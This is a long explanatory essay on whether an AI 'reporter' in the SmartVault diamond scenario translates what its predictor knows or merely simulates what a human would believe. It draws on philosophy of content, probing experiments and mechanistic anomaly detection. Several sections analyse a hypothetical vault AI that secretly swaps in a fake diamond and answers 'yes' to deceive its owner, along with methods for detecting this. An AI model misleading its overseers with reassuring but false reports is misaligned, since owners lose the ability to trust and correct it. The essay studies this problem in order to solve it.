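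Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the thought experiment to a network whose random starting weights happen to equal those of a fully trained model. They conclude that its states would have no content, because no standard would make some of its outputs successes and others failures, though even brief further training would begin to supply one. The coincidence is not a practical concern, since its chance is about one in $10^{4816}$ even for a toy reporter with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each. On the usual account of biological function, a trait has a function if it exists now because earlier versions of it had a certain effect. Unlike the random network, a copy of a trained model meets this condition and inherits the original's functions, because it exists as a result of the training that produced the original weights.

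Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a second case, in which a model trained only to predict text ends up, by luck, with the same weights as a fine-tuned model. They hold that it would have whatever content text prediction can provide, but would lack the content that the other model gained from fine-tuning.

In the vault example, two teams could train identical reporters without any coincidence. Suppose both teams start from the same initial weights and use the same 1,000 easy recordings in the same order. One team gets its labels from people who watch the footage, and the other from a jeweller who opens the vault. All the labels agree, so if the computation is exactly repeatable, the two reporters end up with identical weights. Suppose they are human simulators, and that the first team's reporter gives answers about what viewers believe, while the second team's gives answers about the diamond.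 When shown the same perfect fake, both reporters say "yes", and both owners lose their diamonds. The first reporter is right about what a viewer would believe, but the second is wrong about the diamond. Examining the two networks could not reveal this difference, because they are identical.

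## If two reporters behave alike, can they differ in what they believe or mean?

On a teleosemantic theory, two reporters with identical weights can differ in content because they have different histories. According to interpretationism, by contrast, a system has the beliefs assigned to it by the interpretation that makes the most sense overall of what it does and would do. Two reporters that would always behave alike therefore seem bound to have the same beliefs.

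The view grew out of a project that the philosopher Donald Davidson described in 1973 as radical interpretation, which is interpreting someone without knowing in advance what they believe, want or mean. Davidson's interpreter has only the person's behaviour to go on. David Lewis replied a year later with a version about a man called Karl. Lewis supposes that we know every fact about Karl as a physical system, including what happens inside his head, and asks how to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings from those facts. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) takes Lewis's version as a model for AI research.

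An interpreter has to work out beliefs and meanings together. If Karl says "Es regnet" and we know he believes it is raining, we can guess what the words mean, and if we know what the words mean, we can guess what he believes. But at the start we know neither. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Davidson's remark that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's meaning "is all there is to learn". Davidson thought the same of the speaker's beliefs.

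Daniel Dennett's version is the intentional stance, predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. We can predict a chess computer's next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, even if we know nothing about its program. If such predictions work well enough, Dennett says, the system has beliefs. This approach needs some standard of rationality because, as Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and desires. For example, someone who walks into the rain without a coat might want to stay dry and believe that rain is dry.

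Interpreters exclude such readings with a principle of charity, which has two main forms: choose the interpretation that makes the most of the subject's beliefs true, or choose the one that makes their beliefs most reasonable given their evidence. Richard Grandy's *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973) gives an example in which the two forms support different interpretations. Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher. The only man with a real martini is a philosopher, but he is out in the garden, where Paul can't see him. If we maximise truth, we credit Paul with a true belief about a man he has never seen. It is much more plausible that Paul has a reasonable but false belief about the man in front of him.

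Timothy Williamson has proposed a third form, which maximises the subject's knowledge. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever adapted a version of it to AI. Kim (2024), in *ChatGPT Does Not Mean Anything, Yet*, argues that GPT-4's outputs mean nothing under their version.

### Three ways to read a "yes"

Two reporters can be alike in the weak sense that they give the same answers to the 1,000 training cases. Interpretationists can still say that the two differ in what they believe or mean, because they count what a system *would* do as well as what it has done. The translator and the simulator would give different answers about a perfect fake, so they already differ, even if nobody ever shows them one.

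It is harder to say what the simulator believes. Suppose that a perfect fake is on the pedestal, the predictor has inferred the swap, and the simulator says "yes". At least three interpretations fit:

| Interpretation | "Yes" means | The system believes | It says "yes" in order to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The diamond is there | The diamond is there | Answer correctly |
| Report of opinion | A person would think the diamond is there | The diamond is gone, but a person would think it is there | Answer correctly |
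| Deception | The diamond is there | The diamond is gone, but a person would think it is there | Give the answer a person would accept |

Both forms of charity count against the first interpretation, because it attributes a false belief to the system, and an unreasonable one if the system's evidence includes the predictor's information. If the fake had also fooled the predictor, the two forms would give different results, as they do for Paul. The evidence form would allow that the system had made a reasonable mistake, while the truth form would favour reading "yes" as a remark about appearances, because that makes it true.

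Neither form of charity helps us choose between the other two interpretations, because they assign the same beliefs. We could extend charity to the system's statements and prefer whichever interpretation makes them true, but then we would rarely detect lies.

Asking the simulator more questions doesn't help either. By construction, it answers with whatever a person would think, so under the second interpretation we can put "a person would think that" in front of each answer, and every answer comes out true. If the owner asks, "Never mind what people think, is the diamond really there?", the simulator answers "yes" again, and the same prefix makes that answer true too. To decide whether the simulator is reporting or deceiving, we need to see it do something other than answer questions.

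### The plan that installed the fake

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, quote Robert Stalnaker, who defines believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true.

Suppose that a robber is about to take the diamond and the vault's AI can't stop them. It turns off the lights for two seconds while a robotic arm puts a copy on the pedestal. This would be pointless if the system believed that the diamond would still be there, but it would make sense if the system believed that the diamond would be gone and wanted the footage to look good. That rules out the first interpretation for the vault as a whole.

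The plan also bears on the other two. The search for plans favours those that get a reassuring answer, and a "yes" reassures the owner only because the owner takes it to mean that the diamond is safe. If the system says "yes" because of this effect, we have good reason to call it deception. That would still be largely true if the "yes" were literally a true report about opinion, since people can mislead by saying true things.

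The search may favor deceiving the owner only as a means to a high rating. It selects plans that produce good footage and a reassuring answer, so it would have accepted a plan that kept the real diamond just as readily, and it would have rejected the swap if the only available copy had been clumsy.

If the thief brought the fake and the vault ran its usual routine, we would have none of this evidence. The reporter's "yes" would be the same, but nothing the vault did would depend on whether the stone was real.

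It also matters whose beliefs we are describing. A press officer who reads out a false statement may not know that it is false, even though the company does. The reporter only answers questions, so its behaviour fits all three interpretations about equally well. The reporter, predictor and search together do much more, and "it knew, and it misled the owner" is far easier to defend as a description of the whole system than of the reporter alone.

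### Was there miasma at the party?

A direct translator has to interpret people too, since it answers in their words. Interpreting them gets difficult when their theories are wrong, for example, when they blame the flu on miasma.

To see what charity recommends, imagine that many guests fall ill after each of 20 parties, and people blame miasma every time. According to the AI's model, a flu virus was responsible 19 times and a poisoner once. The word "miasma" could mean at least three things:

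- **Foul air that causes disease.** All 20 of the people's beliefs are then false.
- **Whatever in the air passes the flu from guest to guest.** Then 19 are true, and the one about the poisoned party is false.
- **Whatever makes many guests fall ill together.** Then all 20 are true.

If we maximise truth, we choose the third meaning, and the AI should say that there was miasma at the poisoned party. A human simulator would give the same answer. Christiano and colleagues want the AI to say "no" here, which requires the second meaning. The evidence form of charity allows that meaning, since people who knew nothing about the poisoner made a reasonable mistake.

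But the evidence form also allows the first meaning, because believing in foul air was reasonable before anyone knew about viruses. On that meaning, a translator should say there has never been any miasma. To prefer the second meaning, an interpreter has to give weight to what caused the pattern people were trying to explain, which is closer to a causal theory than to charity. Lewis's preference for natural contents might also help, since a virus is a more natural kind of thing than "whatever makes guests ill".

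So even if the predictor's states have definite contents, the translator's correct answer can depend on how charitably we interpret the people asking. This is less of a problem for diamonds, because nearly everything people believe about diamonds is still true according to the better theory.

### Block's machine

A translator and a simulator could agree on every possible input if the simulated viewer were impossible to fool. Suppose the cameras cover everything and the predictor can infer nothing that a careful viewer would miss. The translator reads the predictor's diamond feature and the simulator works out what the viewer would conclude, but they always give the same answer.

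Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives the best-known argument that inner processing still matters in such cases. Block imagines a machine that can keep up its side of any typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length, and the list is finite because people can only type so fast. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the person replies, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine could talk as sensibly as any person, yet Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster, and that all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. If that is right, two systems can have the same dispositions to speak while only one thinks.

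Nobody could build such a machine. Even for a reporter whose only input was a single black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 pixels, the table would need

$$2^{400} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{120}$$

entries, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Block's answer was that the machine only needs to be possible in principle, because the argument is about what intelligence is. But the numbers do matter for practical purposes. Any real system that answers well across a huge range of inputs must be doing something cleverer than looking answers up. They don't tell us which clever thing it is doing, since the translator and the simulator both pass this test.

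Interpretationists can respond to Block by restricting their theory so that good behaviour is evidence of belief only if the right sort of processing produces it, and a giant table isn't the right sort. Lewis's version allows this because it starts from all the physical facts. Chalmers describes an AI counterpart to Lewis's version, "computational interpretation", which starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about its surroundings. Davidson added a different restriction, on history, and held that Swampman would have no thoughts.

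A restricted theory could distinguish the two reporters that always agree, because only one of them reaches its answer by simulating a viewer. But we would then need a reason to count some inner differences and ignore others. The theory would also be closer to its main rival, representationalism, which *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes as the search for inner representations that could constitute a system's beliefs and desires.

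The other response is to accept that systems with the same dispositions have the same beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain that interpretationism requires patterns in a system's overall behaviour but does not require those patterns to have particular inner correlates. Simon Goldstein, who has written an interpretationist account of ChatGPT with Harvey Lederman, defends a similar position in a comment on the newsletter pauldfr. He argues that beliefs exist if they are part of the best theory of behaviour, just as tectonic plates exist if they are part of the best theory of the geological data. On his view, such beliefs are perfectly real whether or not the system has structured inner representations.

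DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that interpretationism ascribes mental states to AI systems too freely, and Block's machine is an extreme case. For the two reporters, though, it is quite attractive to accept that they believe and mean the same things. A human simulator is dangerous because it repeats people's mistakes, so a simulator of someone who never makes any would not mislead the owner.

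### What difference would remain?

The two reporters would still differ in ways that matter to their developers. Only the translator would break if the predictor stored its information differently. If the developers improved the predictor while keeping its diamond feature intact, the translator's answers would improve with it. The simulator would still be limited by what its viewer could work out, so the two would start to disagree about some fakes.

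Further training could also make two reporters that behave alike begin to behave differently. Take two tiny networks, one of which multiplies its input by 4, while the other multiplies it by 2 and then by 2 again. They give the same output for every input. Now train each network for one gradient descent step on the input 1 with a target output of 5, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.01. The first network's multiplier goes from 4 to 4.01. In the second network, both 2s become 2.02, so it now multiplies its input by about 4.08. Its overall multiplier has changed about eight times as much as the first network's, so the two networks now give different outputs for every input except 0.

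An interpretationist can fairly say that these are also differences in disposition. The two reporters answer every question alike, but they respond differently to a new predictor or a training update. Whether they behave alike therefore depends on which interventions we consider. Developers can do much more to a reporter than ask it questions, so they have less reason than Davidson's interpreter to consider only its answers.

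### Do language models behave like believers?

All this assumes that a system's behaviour is orderly enough to interpret. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether this is true of language models. They think the evidence that these models have internal representations is strong, but they are less sure that the models have stable dispositions to act, which interpretationists require.

They don't think it matters that a model acts mainly by producing text, because a person who could only type would still have beliefs. They also cite research on the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. An early version of ChatGPT made more generous offers if it had previously played the second role. Coding agents give even better evidence, because they break a task into parts, write code, run tests and change their plans when something fails,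 and this behavior is easy to describe in terms of beliefs and goals.

On the other side, Goldstein and Levinstein note that an agent's goals come from its user's prompt, that each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and that alignment training may produce only shallow tendencies that shift with the wording of a request. The first point seems weak, since employees also get many of their goals from someone else.

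They consider instability the most serious problem. Small changes in a prompt can produce very different answers, which makes it hard to find one set of beliefs behind them all. They offer two replies. One is that each session is a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, a position Goldstein also takes in the newsletter comment. The other is that the model has a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe.

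These replies lead to opposite conclusions about a human simulator. Suppose a language model tells Ann that the diamond is in the vault and tells Ben that it isn't, because that is what each of them would conclude. On the first reply, Ann and Ben are talking to two agents with different beliefs, neither of which is withholding anything, while on the second they are talking to one agent that is lying to Ann, Ben or both. We could look for evidence by asking the model in both conversations to operate a robot and recover the diamond. If the robot goes straight to the same drainpipe each time, a single belief about where the diamond is explains its behavior better than two different beliefs would.

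In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned the interpretationist's question into a statistical test. They gave models 500 cases for each of three questions: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would score higher. For each case they requested 16 outputs, some of them probability estimates and others decisions, such as whether to take a bet at certain odds.

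They then assumed that a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 outputs. For a yes-or-no decision $a_j$, their formula is

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(z) = \log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are constants for each kind of decision. The formula is deliberately simple. If any relation between $z$ and the outputs were allowed, one number could encode arbitrary behaviour, and a good fit would mean nothing. This is the statistical counterpart of excluding people who think that rain is dry.

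Smolin and Wilder estimated $z$ from a model's probability judgements and used it to predict the model's decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions put outputs in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the results. Smolin and Wilder conclude that describing highly capable models as having beliefs is useful, at least in settings like these.

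A human simulator could pass this test easily. If it based all 16 outputs on how confident a viewer would be, that confidence would be the hidden number, and by the test's standard the simulator would firmly believe that the fake is a diamond. Coherent answers are therefore not evidence that a reporter is a direct translator.

But Smolin and Wilder also check whether a model's outputs carry information about the truth that $z$ leaves out, and they found little of it in capable models. The same check could expose a simulator if it covered the vault's actions as well as the reporter's answers. Suppose the answers imply 99% confidence in all of 100 cases, 50 with real diamonds and 50 with known fakes, but the vault posts a guard by the pedestal in 45 of the real cases and only 2 of the fake ones. Then something in the system is tracking whether the diamond is real, and the reporter's answers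 don't reveal it.

Chalmers wants to go further and build a "thought log", a running record of an AI system's most important attitudes, including what it judges to be true, with what probability, and what its goals are. The simulator's log might record a 97% probability that the stone is fake, a 99% probability that a viewer will take it for a diamond, and the goal of giving the viewer's answer. The translator's log might not mention the viewer at all. Lewis admitted that interpreting Karl from complete physical knowledge was not a real-life task, but Chalmers thinks the equivalent task is more realistic for AI because researchers can record nearly everything a network computes.

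Sceptics may object that a network has no mind and so can't believe anything. Chalmers responds by defining more general attitudes that don't require a mind, in the sense that even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a target for it. In a later work, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he calls such states "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" and assigns them to the virtual entity that persists through a single conversation.

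Renaming the attitude doesn't determine its content, however. Researchers would need a theory of content to know whether to write "the stone is a diamond" or "the stone will look like a diamond" in the log. Chalmers expects a good theory to combine the information a state carries with the way the system uses it. He calls it a tricky question whether a language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world, but he thinks such models can at least represent the structure of the non-linguistic world.

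## Can a model's internal structure show which reporter it is?

A thought log like the one Chalmers proposes would need a rule for deciding whether a state is about the stone or about how the stone will look. Structural theories of content base the rule on resemblance. On these theories, a system's states represent things in the world at least partly because the relations among the states match the relations among those things.

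Take a map of three towns. Town A is west of town B, and B is west of town C. On the map, A's dot is left of B's, and B's is left of C's. Let $f$ pair each dot with its town. The pairing preserves the relation if, for any two dots $x$ and $y$,

$$x \text{ is left of } y \iff f(x) \text{ is west of } f(y)$$

The relations inside a network can differ in kind from the relations they represent. A network could store the three towns as activations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, with lower activations representing towns further left. Rats have brain cells that are each most active in one familiar place, and the cells for neighbouring places excite each other strongly. In some models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these connections to find a short path before the rat moves.

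Williams lists Robert Cummins, Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski, and Nicholas Shea among the defenders of structural theories. The approach is attractive for models trained on text because one thing can match the structure of another without direct contact, as a map matches a coastline.

### Newman's objection

But such matches are too easy to find, as the mathematician Max Newman argued against Bertrand Russell in 1928. Whatever pattern we want, any collection with the right number of members has some relation among its members with that pattern. The activations 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 match the three towns in order from west to east, but they also match any three kings in order of reign and any three stones in order of weight.

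Newman's objection is weaker if we fix the pairing before we check whether the structures match. If we assign three activations to three towns in advance, they will be in the right order by luck one time in six. With ten of each, the chance is about one in 3.6 million. So a researcher who fits a pairing on some cities and tests it on others can rule out coincidence. But the same states may also match a second structure with the same pattern. If a predictor's states match the layout of the vault, they probably also match the layout of the picture the camera will show.

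Defenders of structural theories therefore agree that resemblance isn't enough, and most of them require the system to exploit it. An exploited correspondence is one that the system's processing uses and that explains its success. Williams, following Shea, divides this into two tests:

- **Causal sensitivity.** The relations among the internal states must affect later processing. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and their shades might happen to match something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to those shades.
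- **Relevance to success.** The system must do better at its task because the match is good. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to those distances, asteroids don't explain how it catches flies.

The second test has to rule out the by-product explanation, that a language model's states match the world only because they match the statistics of text.

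Harding's three criteria for language models have a similar purpose. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) and Williams describe them, a pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Researchers can look for the information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off the activations, and for its use by altering the activity and checking whether performance suffers. *Representation in large language models* rejects the third criterion, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves.

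The third criterion is the important one for the vault, because the owner wants to know whether a state is wrong when the pedestal holds a fake. The information a state carries can't settle this. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone wearing glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. Their visual states carry just as much information about the object as anyone else's, so the amount of information gives no reason to call those states mistaken.

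### Colours, cities and months

Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared three language models' activations for colour words with a standard coordinate system for perceived colour. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. According to Williams, the match was modest but statistically significant.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found a closer match for space and time. They gave Llama-2 models the names of places and historical figures and fitted linear probes, which predict a number from a weighted sum of activations. On names not used in the fitting, the probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.88 to 0.91 for latitude and longitude and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death. $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

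*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested the by-product explanation on the same names, using static word vectors. These are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which other words each word appears near, so no network processes the name in context. A probe on these vectors scored 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. The probe may have relied on very indirect clues. Names of places further east were closer to British spellings such as "learnt", and those further west were closer to "ucla".

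Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which don't confuse two towns with the same name, did much better:

| On the same held-out names | Coordinates ($R^2$) | Typical error | Year of death ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static vectors for Wikipedia entries | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89–0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Llama-2's advantage came mostly from putting places in the right country. Guessing the average location of each place's true country gives an $R^2$ of about 0.96. Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding can't show that language models have a model of the world, but doesn't conclude that they lack one.

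Barenholtz also fitted probes on four continents and tested them on a fifth. Every representation did worse than guessing the average, and for places in the Americas the typical longitude error with Llama-2 was about 150 degrees. This seems to count against an internal world map, but the errors may be partly due to the type of probe. If a model stores longitude along a curve, a straight line fitted to one part of the curve will miss the rest. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports signs that models represent longitude non-linearly.

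Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain where such curves come from. Language models arrange the twelve months in a circle. Suppose each word $i$ has a time of year $t_i$ when people use it most. Then the probability that two words appear near each other is

$$P(i,j) = P(i)\,P(j)\,\big[1 + K(t_i - t_j)\big]$$

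where $K$ is larger for words whose times of year are closer together. Karkada and colleagues prove that vectors learned from statistics with this symmetry form a circle. They then deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics of Wikipedia, and the circle survived. Words like "ski" and "hurricane" also have seasons, and their links to the months were enough to restore the order.

This weakens the contrast between matching text and matching the world. The statistics have their shape because the seasons affect what people write, and no small set of sentences produces it. But a model could use that shape without using anything about its cause, so we still need to find cases where what people write differs from what is true.

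Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that when a language model answers "Warsaw" to a question about Poland's capital, some of its layers add a particular vector to the one for "Poland". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". The edit had no effect in 37% of cases, but it often produced the right city or moved it up the model's ranking. Williams takes this as some evidence of causal sensitivity. It is weaker evidence of success, because the relation could be between countries and their capitals or between words that often occur together.

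To decide between these, Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations towards the true pairs, such as Australia and Canberra, and separately towards the more common word pairs, such as Australia and Sydney. The adjustment that improves performance more shows which match the model uses. For a model trained only on prediction, "performance" has to mean giving likely words a high probability, for the reason the Warsaw case showed. Chen and colleagues (2023) ran part of such an experiment. They pushed two models' activations for city names away from the cities' true coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming the country. But the researchers measured only whether the answers were true, although both models had been trained only on prediction, and they didn't try adjusting activations towards word statistics.

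### Boards and orbits

Board games make such experiments easier because researchers know the true state of the board at every move. Othello-GPT has 25.3 million parameters and learned from 20 million randomly generated games of Othello. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that it almost always follows the rules, giving illegal moves a total probability of at most about 7%, even late in the game. They also describe earlier work in which researchers changed the model's predicted next move by editing its internal board, which therefore passes the test of causal sensitivity. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, without using labelled boards.

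Other results are less encouraging. Cao and colleagues also describe a version trained on real championship games. It sometimes accepts a move after one opening and rejects it after another, even though both lead to the same board position.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reuse the board when they learn a new task. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned models on a few examples, and checked whether different lists of moves that led to the same board got the same answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one with no earlier training scored 0.71. They also trained a model to draw the board, and its drawings were often wrong but still allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board. The model had recovered only enough of the board to predict the next moves,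 much as the SmartVault's predictor can do its job without separating a diamond from a fake that never affects the footage.

They also trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. But when they fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, its predictions implied a different and nonsensical law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems. The task may explain part of this failure. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but its orbit hardly depends on its mass, so representing mass would have done little to improve the model's predictions during its original training.

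These results about predictors make it plausible that a predictor could have a usable state for the diamond, but they also show that excellent predictions don't guarantee one. We can't use them to determine which reporter we have, because a translator and a simulator can share the same predictor. To determine that, we have to see which of the predictor's states the reporter responds to.

### Changing the diamond and keeping the picture

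Williams's experiment pulls apart two structures that normally go together, and the same can be done for the vault. Suppose the predictor has a variable for whether the diamond is there, and the developers know where it is. They could then proceed as follows:

1. Run the predictor on a plan where the diamond stays on its pedestal, and save all its states.
2. Run it on a plan where a clumsy thief carries the diamond out in full view, and save those states too.
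3. Return to the first run, replace the value of the diamond variable with the value from the second, hold the predicted footage fixed, and read the reporter's answer.
4. Do the reverse, which is the footage test from the discussion of causal theories: keep the diamond variable from the first run and use the second run's empty pedestal.

Anyone can label both plans. But the third step creates a situation the developers could never label, in which the diamond is gone and the camera shows it in place.

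The table gives each reporter's probability that the diamond is there. The disjunctive reporter answers "yes" if the diamond is there or a person would think so. The blended reporter gives a weighted average, 70% translator and 30% simulator.

| Diamond variable | Predicted footage | Translator | Simulator | Disjunctive | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Diamond | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
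| Gone | Diamond | 1% | 99% | 99% | 30% |
| Present | Empty pedestal | 99% | 1% | 99% | 70% |
| Gone | Empty pedestal | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The four reporters agree in the first and last rows, the only ones that occur in training. The middle rows distinguish all four. They also show the proportions of the blend, since changing only the diamond variable lowers the blended answer about 70% as much as it lowers the translator's.

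Both middle rows are necessary. A predictor may compute early on that viewers will be satisfied, and a simulator could read that state instead of the finished footage. Replacing the footage would then leave the simulator's answer at "yes", so it would look like a translator, but changing the diamond variable would show that it is a simulator.

The test could also go wrong if the predictor stores the diamond's location in several places and the developers change only one. A translator that reads another will still say "yes" and look like a simulator. The edited states may also be unlike any the reporter saw in training, so its answer might just be an error caused by unfamiliar input. An edit can also be made at too late a layer to work fully. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes a model that had learned Othello in two notations, which use different tokens for the same moves. Rotating its activations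 at any of the first seven layers switched it from one notation to the other almost perfectly. At the eighth and last layer, the same rotation worked well early in the game but became less effective with each move, because the earlier layers had already analysed the game in the old notation.

### Finding the variable

The more serious difficulty is that developers don't know where the diamond variable is. Matching a network to a higher-level description requires an alignment, a specification of which parts of the network correspond to which variable and how to convert their values. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) notes that the conversion for inputs and outputs follows directly from how people use and train the network, but researchers have to discover the rest by experiment. The SmartVault's footage is an output, so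 developers can replace it easily. The diamond variable is somewhere between the inputs and outputs, and converting its values into "present" and "gone" is what a direct translator does.

An obvious way to look for the diamond variable is to fit a probe on the 1,000 easy cases. But in those cases the diamond is there exactly when a viewer would think so, so the probe may find a state that tracks the viewer's opinion instead. If the developers changed that state, believing it to be the diamond variable, a simulator that reads it would switch to "no" and look like a translator, while a real translator would keep saying "yes" and look like a simulator.

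Allowing more complicated alignments can make a match less informative. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm for its task if the alignment can be as complicated as we like. They even found alignments that passed every intervention test in language models with random weights. This result is a modern counterpart of Newman's objection, and it shows that adding interventions doesn't fully answer that objection. Requiring the alignment to be linear blocks the proof, but the circle of months shows that models don't store everything along straight lines. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They found that simpler alignments were enough as training went on, which suggests that complexity should count against an alignment even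 if there is no sharp limit.

Under ontology mismatch, there may be no single variable to find. Othello-GPT is a mild example, because relabeling the squares was enough to solve the problem. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) explains that researchers can read its board with linear probes if they label each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of black or white. A predictor that tracks atoms would be a much harder case, because "the diamond is gone" would correspond to a vast number of arrangements of atoms. To change the diamond and nothing else, developers would have to know which arrangements count as a diamond on a pedestal.

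One reply is that developers could test a candidate variable by setting it to "gone", letting the predictor continue, and seeing what else changes. If the variable is about the diamond, the predictor should now forecast that a pressure plate under the stone will register a change and that a jeweller will find nothing genuine. If it is about the viewer's opinion, the predictor should forecast that the viewer will raise the alarm and the plate's reading will stay the same. This test can only distinguish candidates that lead to different predictions, so it doesn't help with a fake that nothing in the data would ever expose.

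### The usual reason

The Alignment Research Center proposed a method that doesn't require finding the variable. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano described in November 2022, starts from cases where the diamond appears on camera because it really is there. The developers look for an explanation of why the predictor's weights produce this pattern. When the predictor expects the diamond to appear in a new case, they check whether the same explanation applies.

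For example, the picture might usually stay the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture still stays the same, but the reason is now that the robber built something that reflects light the same way. Even an atom-for-atom copy would count as abnormal, since the original atoms didn't stay in place. The explanation could be written entirely in terms of atoms and light, without mentioning diamonds, so the method could in principle work under ontology mismatch.

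In practice there will be many reasons, and the developers won't know which are bad. Christiano suggests assuming only that the bad ones account for less than some small share $\varepsilon$ of the training cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of those cases might then be the full set of good ones. A new case is suspicious if some such set fails to explain it. Suppose the reasons and their shares are:

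| Why the diamond appears on camera | Share of training cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% |
| The lock stops a thief | 9.85% |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.10% |
| An ingenious new defence stops a thief | 0.05% |

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2%, a set that leaves out tampering still covers enough cases, so the method flags tampering. Every acceptable set includes the lock, so the lock passes. But an acceptable set can leave out the ingenious defence, so the method flags that too, although the diamond is safe. This is a serious drawback, because an owner uses a powerful AI partly to get defences that nobody has thought of. In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's post, the forum user Vaniver argued that the important cases are typically those in which people want things done for unusual reasons.

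Christiano's tentative answer uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or a new defence stops the thief, both sensors look normal because the diamond is safe. Both causal paths pass through the diamond's safety before they reach the sensors. A robber who tampers with both sensors produces the same readings by a path that doesn't. The method would look for the earliest point that the histories of both sensors share and accept any case that passes through it. This requires a precise notion of explanation, which the Alignment Research Center didn't have in 2022. The center also expected that finding explanations for large networks would be hard and might be impossible.

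The Alignment Research Center is still working on this in 2026. It describes its current research as theoretical work on how to produce formal mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do.

Some simpler detectors don't need a theory of explanation. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models trained to answer accurately when a prompt begins with "Alice" and by an unreliable rule when it begins with "Bob". The detector learns the normal range of internal readings from Alice's easy questions, then measures how far a new case falls outside that range. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many similar detectors. Some worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks, and the researchers judged the technique unready for high-stakes use.

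A distance from the normal range can be large just because the input is odd, even if the model handles it in the ordinary way, so it is also not quite what Christiano wanted. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) comes closer to the original idea. It compares a new case with a trusted set using influence functions, which estimate how far a model's outputs on two examples depend on the same parameters. If the new output doesn't depend on the parameters that produce the trusted ones, it probably has a different cause. For the vault, the trusted set would be the easy cases, but the method would still have to tell a perfect fake from an ingenious lock.

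## What do experiments show about reporters in real models?

To find out whether a reporter translates or simulates, researchers need cases where the right answer differs from the one a person would give, and where they know both. A fake that nobody can detect can't serve as a test case, so researchers create the difference themselves, for example by training a model to repeat a known mistake or by hiding the truth from whoever supplies the labels.

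Many of these experiments use truth probes. A truth probe takes a language model's activations for a statement and estimates how likely the statement is to be true, which makes it a very small reporter.

### Looking for truth without labels

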